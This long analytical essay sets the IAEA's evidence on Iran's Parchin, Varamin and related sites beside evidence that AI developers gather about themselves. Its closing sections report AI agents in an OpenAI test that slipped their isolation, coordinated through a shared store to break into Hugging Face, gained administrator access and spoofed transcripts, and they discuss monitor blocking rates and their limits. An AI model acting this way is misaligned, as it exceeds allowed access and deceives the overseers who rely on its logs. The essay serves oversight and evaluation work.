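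The effect is simpler to see in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − d)

One clean result from the strong test divides the odds by 100. The weak test needs about 46 independent clean results to do the same. Taking many swipes from one rebuilt room would not help much, because they are not independent. If new plasterboard covers the old wall, all 46 swipes would miss any traces on it.

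Inspectors do not know d, because they do not know how well the crews cleaned. Suppose they think the clean-up was equally likely to have been superficial, leaving a 99 per cent chance of detection, or thorough, leaving a 9.5 per cent chance. Finding no uranium then lowers the probability of past work from 50 to about 31 per cent. It also raises the probability of a thorough clean-up from 50 to about 65 per cent, because a superficial one would probably have left detectable traces of any uranium.

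The starting probability also has to come from outside the formula. At Parchin it came largely from information that member states had given the IAEA. Kelley compared that information with the claims about mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq that the United States presented to the United Nations in 2003, which turned out to be false. A weak test cannot correct a bad starting estimate, so inspectors who start with poor intelligence will still be relying on it after the samples come back clean.

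### The weight of two particles

The Parchin samples were not completely clean, so the question is how much two particles should count. That depends on how many stray particles inspectors would expect in a building where nobody had used uranium, and how many more they would expect if somebody had. If particles turn up independently, the chance of finding exactly two when the average is m is:

m² × e^(−m) ÷ 2

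Inspectors can compare this chance under the two explanations. The table again starts from 50 per cent and uses invented averages.

| Stray particles expected | Extra particles expected if people used uranium | Probability of past use after finding two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 10 | Under 1% |

Two particles would be strong evidence of past use in a very clean environment, but nearly useless as evidence where stray particles are common. If any past use should have left a lot of uranium, finding only two particles is strong evidence against it, which is essentially Porter's argument. The disagreement about the footnote is therefore mostly about how many particles to expect, on average, with and without past use.

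The IAEA can estimate the averages better than anyone else, since it has years of swipes from other buildings in Iran, but it has not published a comparison. The calculation may also overstate the evidence, because if the two grains were pieces of one, they should count as a single find. For this reason, Heinonen's call for new samples was sensible. A few more swipes from Parchin, and some from similar buildings nearby, would have done more to settle the matter than further study of the footnote.

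### From the clean-up to guilt

When samples say little, people turn to the clean-up itself and ask why a state with nothing to hide would tear out the walls. The argument has four premises:

1. The work removed or covered evidence that inspectors wanted.
2. The state did the work because it expected inspectors.
3. Its purpose was to keep them from learning something.
4. The thing it wanted to hide was undeclared nuclear work.

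The claim that the work removed evidence is well supported for Parchin's main building but much more doubtful for the field 500 metres away. Analysts who treat the whole 25 hectares as one clean-up weaken their case, because critics can easily attack the claim about the field.

The timing also strongly links the cleaning at Parchin to the inspectors. The link is weaker at Lavisan-Shian, where the demolition came before the request, and missing at Varamin, where nobody was asking for a visit. Yet of the three sites, Varamin is where the later samples best fit the IAEA's suspicions. A state can destroy evidence while closing down a secret project, even when no inspection is expected, so the absence of a request does not clear the state.

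The purpose of the work is harder to judge, and satellite images cannot establish it, but concealment is the most probable. It would explain both the new walls and roof and the timing. A routine renovation would explain the walls and roof, but the timing would have to be a coincidence. Kelley's theory that Iran was testing the IAEA and Iran's explanation that it was repairing roads are both weak, as discussed earlier.

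The argument depends mostly on the premise that Iran was hiding nuclear work. But a state with no nuclear work to hide may have other secrets. Swipes could reveal which explosives a factory handles, so its crew might scrub the building before a visit for that reason alone.

Two things count against this explanation. First, Iran had let inspectors enter buildings at the same complex and take samples there in 2005, so it could evidently accept some exposure. It might have become more cautious by 2012, when it faced heavier sanctions and open talk of military strikes. Second, traces of explosive chemicals would have supported Iran's own account of the building, so if there were any, scrubbing them away destroyed its best evidence. An army might still do so to protect a secret formula, but Iran never claimed to have done this.

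How strongly stripping a building suggests guilt depends on how much more often guilty states would do it than innocent ones. Suppose a guilty state would strip the building 80 per cent of the time and an innocent one 20 per cent. Seeing the work should then raise a 50 per cent suspicion to 80 per cent. If an innocent state would do it 60 per cent of the time, suspicion should rise only to 57 per cent. Nobody has a reliable figure for innocent states, partly because states with nothing to hide rarely become famous cases.

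One good reason to think the figure is low is that an innocent state would lose the best evidence in its favour by stripping its building. If it left the building alone, it could expect the strong test to lower suspicion from 50 to about 1 per cent. If it stripped the building and suspicion rose to 80 per cent, a clean result from the weak test would lower suspicion only to about 78 per cent.

This reasoning assumes that the state trusts the laboratories, knows what its own people did in the building, and is not worried about stray particles. Any of these assumptions might be wrong for a defence ministry, and an officer who orders the work may care more about his superiors' opinion than the IAEA's.

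Even if the inference holds, it supports only a modest conclusion, because a state may hide the traces of a project it has already ended. In 2015 the IAEA assessed that it had no credible indications of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive after 2009, and the clean-up at Parchin is not by itself a reason to date the work any later.

### Parchin since 2015

The IAEA does not appear to have returned to the site. According to *Taleghan 2* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024), the compound looked abandoned for several years after the clean-up. Taleghan 2 is the archive documents' name for the northernmost building, which Amano did not visit, and Taleghan 1 is the main building. From 2021, satellite images showed a vehicle occasionally parked by the northern building and new equipment or material stacked along its side.

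On 25 October 2024 Israel bombed four buildings at Parchin. Three were for mixing missile propellant. The strike destroyed the fourth, Taleghan 2. The Institute for Science and International Security said a Western government had told it of recent weapons-related work there. The Institute thought the building had probably held equipment for making very pure plastic explosive, but could not say whether anyone had used it. Such explosives also have ordinary military uses. One Israeli government source said sending a message was among the reasons for the attack.

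That November, Grossi was asked about the strike and said the IAEA had no information that nuclear material had ever been at the building. The Institute complained that he had not mentioned the particles found next door in 2015. His answer was reasonable because the question was about a different building. The complaint was also reasonable, because a listener could easily have concluded that the whole site had tested clean.

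Within ten days of the strike, crews had put a makeshift roof over the ruins and screens around the debris. The Institute saw this as an effort to hide the removal of sensitive equipment. That may be right, but almost any army would hide the wreckage of a military building from the country that had just bombed it. Such covers are weaker evidence of guilt in 2024 than they were in 2012, because an innocent state would be nearly as likely as a guilty one to put them up.

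Iran began rebuilding Taleghan 2 around May 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Construction Identified at Taleghan 2* (2025). Iran International's *Iran rebuilding at nuclear site with alleged weapons past, think tank says* (2025) reported that the building was not struck in the June 2025 war, so the war did not directly interrupt the work. That autumn, satellites photographed a cylindrical vessel about 36 metres long and 12 metres across inside a new domed building, according to Iran International's *Iran resumes building at alleged former nuclear weapons site* (2025). The Institute said the imagery alone could not fully settle what the vessel was. Based on its outside dimensions, the vessel has roughly thirteen times the volume of the chamber that Iran allegedly installed in 2000.

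The Independent's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly rebuilding key military sites amid US tensions* reports that the building was an open skeleton in October 2025 and had a metallic roof in November. By 16 February 2026, what experts described as a concrete structure hid the building completely. Analysts know about the cylinder only because a satellite passed over before the roof was built.

In March 2026 Israeli jets hit the compound again. i24NEWS's *Satellite imagery shows heavy damage at Iranian nuclear test facility* reports the Israeli military's claim that Iran was restoring the site for sensitive weapons research. Repairs started in June, and Sada Elbalad's *إيران تعيد بسرعة بناء منشأة عسكرية سرية مرتبطة ببرنامجها للأسلحة النووية* describes crews capping the bomb holes with reinforced concrete. By 13 September a large fabric cover lay over the work, and crews were adding concrete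 around the sides.

Outlook India's *Is Iran Rebuilding Its Nuclear Programme After US Strikes?*, which attributes the March strikes to the United States, reported that the Institute cautioned in July that the images showed repairs but did not establish that weapons work had resumed. An army that has lost the same building to bombs twice has an obvious reason to encase its replacement in concrete. The cylinder is better evidence of the building's purpose than the concrete, but learning more about the cylinder is hard without going inside.

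The rebuilding also makes any future samples from the older building harder to interpret. Explosions have scattered debris around the compound, lorries and diggers have crossed it for months, and new explosive work may be taking place near the room where the technicians wiped the walls in 2015. If inspectors return and find a third particle of processed uranium, they will have to work out whether it dates from 2003 or last year.

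## Evidence that cleaning a site cannot reach

Bombing and rebuilding have disturbed Parchin so much that another particle from its ground might prove very little. But washing or burying the surfaces at a site cannot change a satellite photograph taken years earlier, a foreign exporter's records, or the weight of uranium stored in another building. The IAEA relied heavily on this kind of evidence in the comprehensive report it sent to its Board of Governors on 31 May 2025 (GOV/2025/25). The Board had asked for an assessment "based on all information available", and the IAEA linked Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan to a single undeclared programme.

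### Pictures, papers and witnesses

Archived satellite images let inspectors check claims that a government makes years later. In March 2022 Iran said that Varamin had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until 2004. The IAEA checked commercial images from 1999 to 2004 and found that they did not support this. Iran had also said that there was no activity in Marivan's support area between 1994 and 2018, but satellite images contradicted this.

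The satellite record is thin in its early years because the first commercial satellite that could pick out objects a metre across was launched only in 1999. Images can also suggest a link between sites without establishing it. In the summer of 2018, while items were leaving Turquzabad, the agency saw trucks there with "similar features" to trucks at Marivan. The similarity is worth following up, but many trucks look alike in satellite images.

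Imports leave records in the supplier's country as well as the buyer's. In 1991 Iran imported 1,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, 400 of uranium tetrafluoride and 400 of uranium dioxide without reporting them. According to the IAEA, the supplier state confirmed the transfers only after repeated enquiries, and Iran then acknowledged them. Cleaning sites in Iran could not erase the supplier's records, but the agency depended on the supplier state's willingness to share them.

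Inspectors have less power over the buyer's own papers. In September 2005 the IAEA Board urged Iran to provide procurement documents and access to individuals, but Iran had no international legal obligation to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). A state that hands over papers can choose which ones. The IAEA (2006) told the UN Security Council that in January 2005 Iran showed inspectors a copy of one handwritten page about a foreign intermediary's 1987 offer to supply a dismantled centrifuge, drawings and materials for 2,000 machines. The page could not show what Iran bought after that offer.

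Witnesses are useful mainly when they have no reason to agree with each other. Iran said that an organisation from another country had run a mine at Marivan until 1994. The IAEA asked that country, which replied in October 2021 that Iran's information contained nothing "indicating a link" between the organisation's work and the uranium particles. Yet in 2023 the agency called a similar explanation, this one specifically for depleted uranium, "possible", a word that falls well short of confirming it. It is unclear what had changed since 2021.

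Interviews also lose value if the person answering has seen the questions in advance. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA reported conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired confidential IAEA documents, including questions that inspectors intended to ask.

A government's earlier answers also stay on file. In 2022 Iran said that a ministry had sold Marivan's support area to a private individual, who knocked down the buildings to recover metal. In June 2025 it said that the site was abandoned and that scavengers had demolished a building for its iron. Iranian officials spoke of a public park at Lavisan-Shian in 2004, but in 2025 Iran referred to land for an expressway. Some of these differences could come from careless drafting or poor memory after twenty years, but the agency complained that "inaccurate and sometimes contradictory explanations" had seriously obstructed its work.

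### Equipment that left the site

A swipe from Varamin could show that someone had converted uranium there, but not what machinery they had used. The May 2025 report contained an inventory. The Jerusalem Post (2025), drawing on the analysis by Albright's institute, listed small uranium hexafluoride cylinders that were heavily contaminated and possibly full, a solvent for extracting uranium, fluorine-based chemicals and radiation monitors. The cylinders were in a container that staff had rated essential and that was in the most contaminated class.

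Details such as a rating of "essential" must come from documents or from somebody who knew the operation, because nobody could work them out from the dust. Iran's complaint that the agency had never raised the cylinders with it, or shown it a supporting document, is therefore serious. If Iran is right, it had no chance to answer the claim before the Board read it.

The link between Lavisan-Shian and Marivan depends on neutron detectors and their housings. Weapon designers can use a neutron detector to learn whether a neutron source worked, because it registers the burst that the source gives off. Near an explosion, the detector needs a protective housing. In 2022 the IAEA had information that detectors "similar" to those at Marivan had been calibrated at Lavisan-Shian before December 2002. By May 2025 it had reported indications that staff had developed and tested housings at Lavisan-Shian,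 and that an identical housing had been used in an explosive test at Marivan on 15 April 2003.

Identical housings suggest that the two places shared a workshop, supplier or organisation. The housings are a better clue than the detectors, which have many civilian uses, because few civilian users need to protect a detector from a large explosion. But the match appears to be between photographs and documents, and inspectors have not reported finding a housing. A match also cannot show that the test involved uranium.

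### The uranium missing from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory

The part of the case that relies least on foreign intelligence is a gap in Iran's own uranium accounts. It starts with the uranium tetrafluoride in the 1991 shipment. Iran told the IAEA in 2003 that it had converted most of this material to metal at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. The agency dates the experiments to between 1995 and 2000.

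The experiments left metal and solid waste, and Iran declared in 2003–04 how much uranium the waste held. It later sent waste and metal to its Uranium Conversion Facility at Isfahan, where operators dissolved them. Iran declared 302.7 kilograms of natural uranium for this step, close to the amount in 400 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, which is about 303 kilograms. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the waste could have included uranium from other batches.

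In March 2022 inspectors verified the dissolution of the uranium scrap, and the amount they measured did not match Iran's figure. Scrap is hard to measure because the uranium is unevenly spread through it. Once the scrap has dissolved, a small sample represents the whole tank. This probably explains why the agency returned to a question it had set aside in 2014 as measurement uncertainty.

In February 2024 Iran corrected its accounts. The new figures put less uranium in the waste than it had declared twenty years before. This settled the discrepancy at Isfahan, but it opened another one in Tehran, because the laboratory has a balance of its own:

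missing uranium = uranium put into the experiments − (uranium in the metal + uranium in the waste)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 kilograms went into the experiments and 100 came out as metal. Iran first declares that the waste contains the other 200, but inspectors at Isfahan measure 190.

| Figure used for the waste | Gap at Isfahan | Gap at the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Original declaration, 200 kg | 200 − 190 = 10 kg | 300 − (100 + 200) = 0 |
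| Corrected declaration, 190 kg | 190 − 190 = 0 | 300 − (100 + 190) = 10 kg |

The correction moves the ten kilograms from one account to the other. In the real case, the IAEA told Iran in May 2024 that measurement error could not explain the gap at the laboratory. In August and September it told Iran that the gap was larger than it had first said. Iran replied in October that the result was "not correct" and that the Isfahan reports "must be revised". Revising them would have reopened the discrepancy at Isfahan, and the IAEA refused because the Isfahan figures now agreed with its own measurements.

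Iran also argues that the laboratory's material could not have gone missing because it had been under IAEA seal since 2003. A seal can show that nobody opened a container after inspectors closed it, but it cannot show that the estimate of the contents was correct or that no uranium left the laboratory before the seals went on. The IAEA dates the first explosive test of a neutron source from Lavisan-Shian to 15 February 2003, eleven days before Iran's letter confirming its 1991 imports.

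The balance therefore shows that Iran's declarations about these experiments were wrong by more than measurement error. It does not show that anybody hid the missing uranium, because some of it might have gone down a drain or into unrecorded waste. The Board's resolution of June 2025 also left open where the uranium had gone.

The connection to Lavisan-Shian comes from other evidence. In March 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security asked, in its *Analysis of the IAEA’s Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2024), whether the missing uranium was related to the metal disc that workers had drilled there. A year later the agency assessed that the metal in the neutron sources came from about 10 kilograms of undeclared metal made at the laboratory, which matches the weight of the ten discs it had described in 2022. Each disc weighed roughly a kilogram, so the drilled disc could explain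 only a small part of the 10-kilogram gap. Recasting that disc and returning it to declared stock would have helped to fill the gap, so the gap is slight evidence against that possibility, although the missing uranium need not be the discs.

The quantity is also too small to matter much as bomb material. The IAEA's threshold for a "significant quantity" of natural uranium is ten tonnes, a thousand times the weight of the ten discs. The gap matters mainly as a test of Iran's honesty and as a possible trace of weapons research.

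### Joining three sites into one programme

The agency's conclusion depends on several links of this sort. The table gives the ones that Albright and his co-authors or Iran's reply describe.

| Link | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory to Lavisan-Shian | Uranium metal discs, gap in the accounts | The gap does not show where the metal went |
| Lavisan-Shian to Marivan | Matching detector housings | Apparently known only from photographs and documents |
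| Lavisan-Shian to Varamin | The Physics Research Centre set up Varamin in 1997 | One parent body can run separate projects |
| Varamin to Turquzabad | Containers, supported by sample results | Iran says the satellite evidence is one poor image |
| Laboratory to Turquzabad | Particles with the same signature | Iran says the agency never told it of the match |

Sources differ on which three sites made up the programme. UN News (2025) listed Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad in its report on Rafael Grossi's speech to the Board, while the wording of the Board's resolution implies Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. Albright and colleagues list Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan. Their list fits the chronology best, because the agency says the programme ended in the early 2000s and Turquzabad was used to store its remains from 2009.

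Many of the individual findings were old, but Malaya's *Damning IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* describes the conclusions as more definitive than before and pointing more clearly to coordinated, secret work. Albright's team thought the agency should have gone further. They wrote that it had the whole Iranian archive, which covers about 15 other major sites and facilities, but left out the origins of the Fordow enrichment plant. They also thought the word "structured" was misleading because, in their view, weapons work continued after 2003 in a reduced and better hidden form. The agency reported no credible indications of such a programme under way in 2025.

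### Israel's archive and the charge of forgery

The archive is the most informative source in the dispute, but its origin is also the most awkward, because the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, seized it in Tehran in 2018. Since the AMAD Plan's managers had reportedly kept full records, the papers could describe rooms that no longer existed. According to The Jerusalem Post, much of the May 2025 report came from this material.

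Iran responded within days in a note sent to member states as the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran said the assessments of the four locations were "entirely derived" from unsubstantiated Israeli documents. It argued that a technical agency should not rely on a hostile state that had sabotaged Iranian facilities and assassinated Iranian scientists. It also said the Board had closed these matters in 2015.

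The accounting gap came from Iran's own declarations and measurements at Isfahan, and IAEA inspectors took the swipes at Varamin and Turquzabad themselves, so the evidence did not come entirely from third parties. Iran also presented the uranium disc as a new claim, although the IAEA had asked about it in July 2019. Iran's argument from the Board's 2015 decision is weak too, because the Board ended its consideration of what was known then, before anybody had sampled Varamin, Turquzabad or Marivan.

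The complaint about Israel is harder to dismiss. No neutral party watched the papers leave the building, so they lack the chain of custody that inspectors require for a cotton swipe sample. Israel also wanted Iran found in breach. A mostly genuine archive can contain a few altered pages, so confirming nine documents would not prove the tenth genuine. Even an authentic paper may describe a plan that nobody carried out.

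*Iran Response to IAEA Board Report* (2025), a post on the blog Soldier of the Pen, called Iran's accusations against the IAEA's safeguards department unjustified. The blogger described himself as a long-standing member of staff, consultant and supporter of the department. He had reason to defend former colleagues, but he also had experience of how the department worked. It is more useful to ask what the agency does with a document once it has one.

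### How the agency tests what it receives

The IAEA says that it evaluates "all safeguards-relevant information" together, and its reports contain examples of how it does this. When Iran called the photographs of the bunkers at Marivan "fabricated" in May 2022, the IAEA replied that they were consistent with satellite images and with what its inspectors had seen on their visit. It also checked Iran's claim about the foreign mine with the country concerned. Its openness about the unsuccessful searches for the drilled disc also counts in its favour.

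The checks differ in strength. A forger can buy the same satellite images as the agency and make a fake photograph match them, but would find it much harder to predict correctly something that nobody has measured yet. Suppose, using invented figures, that inspectors think a document 70 per cent likely to be genuine. A genuine document might match satellite images 95 per cent of the time, and a good forgery 80 per cent, so a match raises their confidence only to about 73 per cent. If the document reports that a plant converted uranium at a particular place, samples might confirm it 60 per cent of the time if the document is genuine and 5 per cent if it is not. Finding the uranium then raises their confidence to about 97 per cent. The example shows why the swipes at Varamin made the information about that site more credible than any comparison of photographs could.

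Iran disputes this step by alleging sabotage, since a state that forged the documents could also have planted the dust. Iran said its security authorities had found new clues, which it presented to the head of safeguards on 28 May 2025, three days before the report. According to Iran's note, cameras were installed at Turquzabad only after the media had mentioned the site, so no recording of the alleged act exists. Even if the sites were sabotaged, a saboteur could not have produced the gap in the laboratory's accounts.

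Two items from the same archive cannot independently confirm each other. The safety report on the Parchin test has the same date, 15 February 2003, as one of the neutron-source tests in the May 2025 report. If the agency took its date from the safety report, the match adds no evidence. The pictures of the detector housings have the same problem if both sets came from Israel, as Iran's note suggests. Evidence is strongest when its sources have different origins, as when Israeli papers describe a conversion plant and the agency's own cloths pick up conversion dust there.

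### The non-compliance finding of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, for the first time since September 2005. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to MyJoyOnline. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and two of the 35 members did not vote, DW reported. The Board's resolutions from June 2020 onwards had criticised Iran without making a formal finding, according to the Congressional Research Service.

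In its resolution, the IAEA Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to provide "full and timely cooperation regarding undeclared nuclear material and activities" constitute non-compliance. This is narrower than the headlines suggested. The Board did not formally find that Iran had tried to build a weapon, and it did not need to decide what happened in a workshop in 2003. In a separate paragraph, it said that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, which is different from saying that somebody diverted it. Iran stressed this difference, pointing out that the agency had concluded for 2024 that Iran's declared material remained in peaceful use.

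So the breach was obstruction, but the samples mattered because they gave the agency something to ask about. The missing explanations for the uranium particles appear in the resolution's preamble and again at the top of its list of demands. Without the particles, Iran could have argued, as it had over earlier military sites, that the agency's questions had no proven link to nuclear material. The governments that drafted the resolution could instead say that processed uranium was present and that Iran had not given a credible answer in six years of questions.

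The preamble also lists "extensive sanitization" among activities "consistent with concealment efforts". But the finding covers failures since 2019, and crews had razed Lavisan-Shian and most of Varamin fifteen years earlier. Only the later work at Turquzabad and Marivan falls within the period covered. A state that had cleaned everything in 2004 and then answered every question would have been much harder to find in breach on these grounds, whatever it had done before.

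The Board said the case raised questions within the Security Council's competence but put off deciding when to report it to the Council. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and upgraded centrifuges at Fordow. The Board recalled the finding in a June 2026 resolution, which Iran Watch reprinted (IAEA, 2026).

Iran has not met the Board's 2025 demands, and inspectors could make progress on most of them without taking new swipe samples. Iran could explain the particles found at Varamin and Turquzabad, say where the containers went, and hand over the records. The Board also asked for access to places and material and the right to take samples, but the bunker at Marivan that inspectors never entered is gone.

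## Evidence that AI developers collect about themselves

The uranium at Varamin was hard for Iran to dismiss because IAEA inspectors had collected the samples themselves. Outsiders rarely have evidence like that about the most advanced AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and a few other companies train the models, run most of the tests and keep the records on their own computers. Evidence is self-reported when a company publishes its own conclusions. It is self-collected when the company gives outsiders raw records to analyse, as Iran gave the Parchin swipes to the IAEA. It is independently collected when the company lets outsiders run their own tests and keep the results.

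Self-reported evidence is weak, but some questions can hardly be answered without it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that evidence from inside the companies is needed. One example is a test of whether a model can reproduce published research. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. This improvement does not show how much faster a company now builds its next model.

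### A company measures its own work

The most common self-report is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its test results and risks. The developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes the summary. Readers see a success rate, but usually not the records of the individual test runs.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious self-report, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's research and development its model, Claude, performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3 the model does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude did 26 per cent of the measured work at AL4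 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It did more than 90 per cent at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. Staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from the company's July work records, including internal Slack messages, and sorted the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then researched how people and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation.

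With 15,000 tasks, the luck of the draw would shift the result by less than a percentage point. Rating errors could matter much more. Suppose the grader mistook one in five AL3 tasks for AL4 tasks and made no other errors. If the true shares were 10 per cent at AL4 and 80 per cent at AL3, the grader would report:

10 + (80 ÷ 5) = 26 per cent at AL4

The error rate is invented, but the example shows that the published figure could be far too high even with a very large sample. The low February figure is some evidence against this, since a grader that rated all tasks too high would have given high ratings then too, if Anthropic used the same method. But it isn't evidence against confusion between AL3 and AL4, because February may have had far fewer tasks near that boundary.

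A second copy of Claude is also a poor check on the first, because it probably shares the first copy's habits of judgement. Another limitation is that the sample contains only work that left a record. Agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks using software tools, record almost everything they do, whereas a researcher may choose next month's experiments in a conversation that nobody records. The index may therefore overstate Claude's share, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell by how much. It isn't obvious whether the company would want to overstate or understate the figure, as a high one may impress investors but worry regulators. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's view that other developers could produce the same index from their own data and have third parties validate it.

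Anthropic also published figures on monitoring. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any time in August, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. The monitor blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to a human reader.

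The blocking rate, like a clean swipe from a rebuilt room, does not show how much went undetected. Assuming no false alarms, about one action in 42,000 was dangerous if the monitor caught 90 per cent of dangerous actions, and about one in 4,700 if it caught only 10 per cent. Outsiders could not choose between these estimates unless Anthropic published how often the monitor catches planted examples.

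An outside reader can find such gaps even without collecting new evidence. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research. METR (2026) agreed with the company's overall conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it. A survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. METR added that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

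According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had, besides the public documents, an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's own monitoring for signs of faster research, both shared by Anthropic. METR could also compare the company's account with its own earlier tests of Claude models.

### The records of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI then invited METR to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a good example of self-collected evidence, partly because it candidly describes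 the conditions under which METR worked.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Their evidence was a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts recorded the agents' actions and their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data and interview its researchers.

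OpenAI selected the transcripts. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. These are useful for reconstructing the attack but misleading about how common it was, because transcripts without such signs were unlikely to be included. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. This set was much more representative of the agents on the board, though not of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched.

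METR then tested how complete the set was by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. The arithmetic is the same as for the seven random swipes at Parchin, but with a much larger sample. If 5 per cent of the messages had come from agents outside the set, 100 random messages would include at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time. METR estimated that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. Many transcripts lacked small parts, so it estimated that they recorded a bit over 90 per cent of the activity.

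The check was possible because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately. At Parchin, the IAEA had no second record of the spots that Iranian technicians might have wiped and left out. But because METR drew its sample from the board, the check could not reveal messages that agents sent by other routes. Some agents did use other routes, and METR judged from its scans of the transcripts that these carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

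OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR noticed no sign that it had. But at least 96 transcripts showed clear evidence of what METR calls spoofing, in which the agent made the transcript show one command while it ran another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and it acknowledged that skilful spoofing might not be visible in a transcript at all.

By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to a system that ran the software store, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but it had no transcripts from those last days and could not rule it out.

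The investigators had less freedom to choose their questions. OpenAI fixed the period they could study, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. These limits excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used since May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators also could not run the main model involved, an internal research model, to see whether it would behave the same way again.

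The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to go further, including into whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first investigation can establish basic facts sooner.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran the same model. METR found that its analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One described a deceptive attempt to insert malicious changes without making clear that it was deceptive. The R&D Automation Index has a similar weakness, but METR's staff at least checked some of the material by hand and reported the errors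 they found.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The board was full of messages in which agents planned the attack, and OpenAI had little reason to invent them. METR's statements that it saw no large-scale spoofing or successful log editing are less reliable, because they rest on the absence of such evidence from the records.

### Tests that outsiders run

METR also collects its own evidence. In its time-horizon tests, it gives a model software tasks that skilled people have already been timed on, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR starts the runs, so it knows how many there were and can keep the failures along with the successes. In 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what its tasks could measure.

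The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests on developers' models. METR cites an incident report from the institute's cyber testing as an example of other companies' agents improvising message boards. If a developer had run the same test privately, it could have decided whether anyone outside the company learned of the incident.

Even independent testers usually depend on the developer for access to the model. If they send their questions to the company's servers, they must trust that the version answering is the one the company will release or use internally. They could repeat some of the tests on the public version after release, but not on a model that stays inside the company. The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The table applies the four properties from the discussion of Parchin.

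| Evidence | Authentic | Representative | Complete | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D Automation Index | Outsiders cannot check | Recorded work only | Unknown | No |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation | Mostly, apart from spoofed entries | Yes, for agents on the main board | Over 90% of board activity, by METR's estimate | Partly |
| Tests that outsiders run | Yes, if the developer supplies the right model | Limited by the choice of tasks | Yes, for the outsiders' own runs | Mostly |

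### What a hash proves

A digital file can be sealed much more securely than a plastic bag by using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string.

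Suppose a developer tests 200 times whether a model can carry out a dangerous task, and the model succeeds in 60 runs. An employee saves a log of only 160 runs, leaving out 40 of the successes. The company sends an auditor the log's hash on Monday and the log itself on Friday. When the auditor recalculates the hash, it matches, even though the 40 runs are missing.

The match proves that nobody has changed the log since Monday. But the log shows 20 successes in 160 runs, or 12.5 per cent, when the true rate was 60 in 200, or 30 per cent. The hash would match whether or not the log was complete on Monday. The employee need not have been dishonest, because engineers may discard runs that they believe a software fault has spoiled, and they may look harder for faults in results they did not expect.

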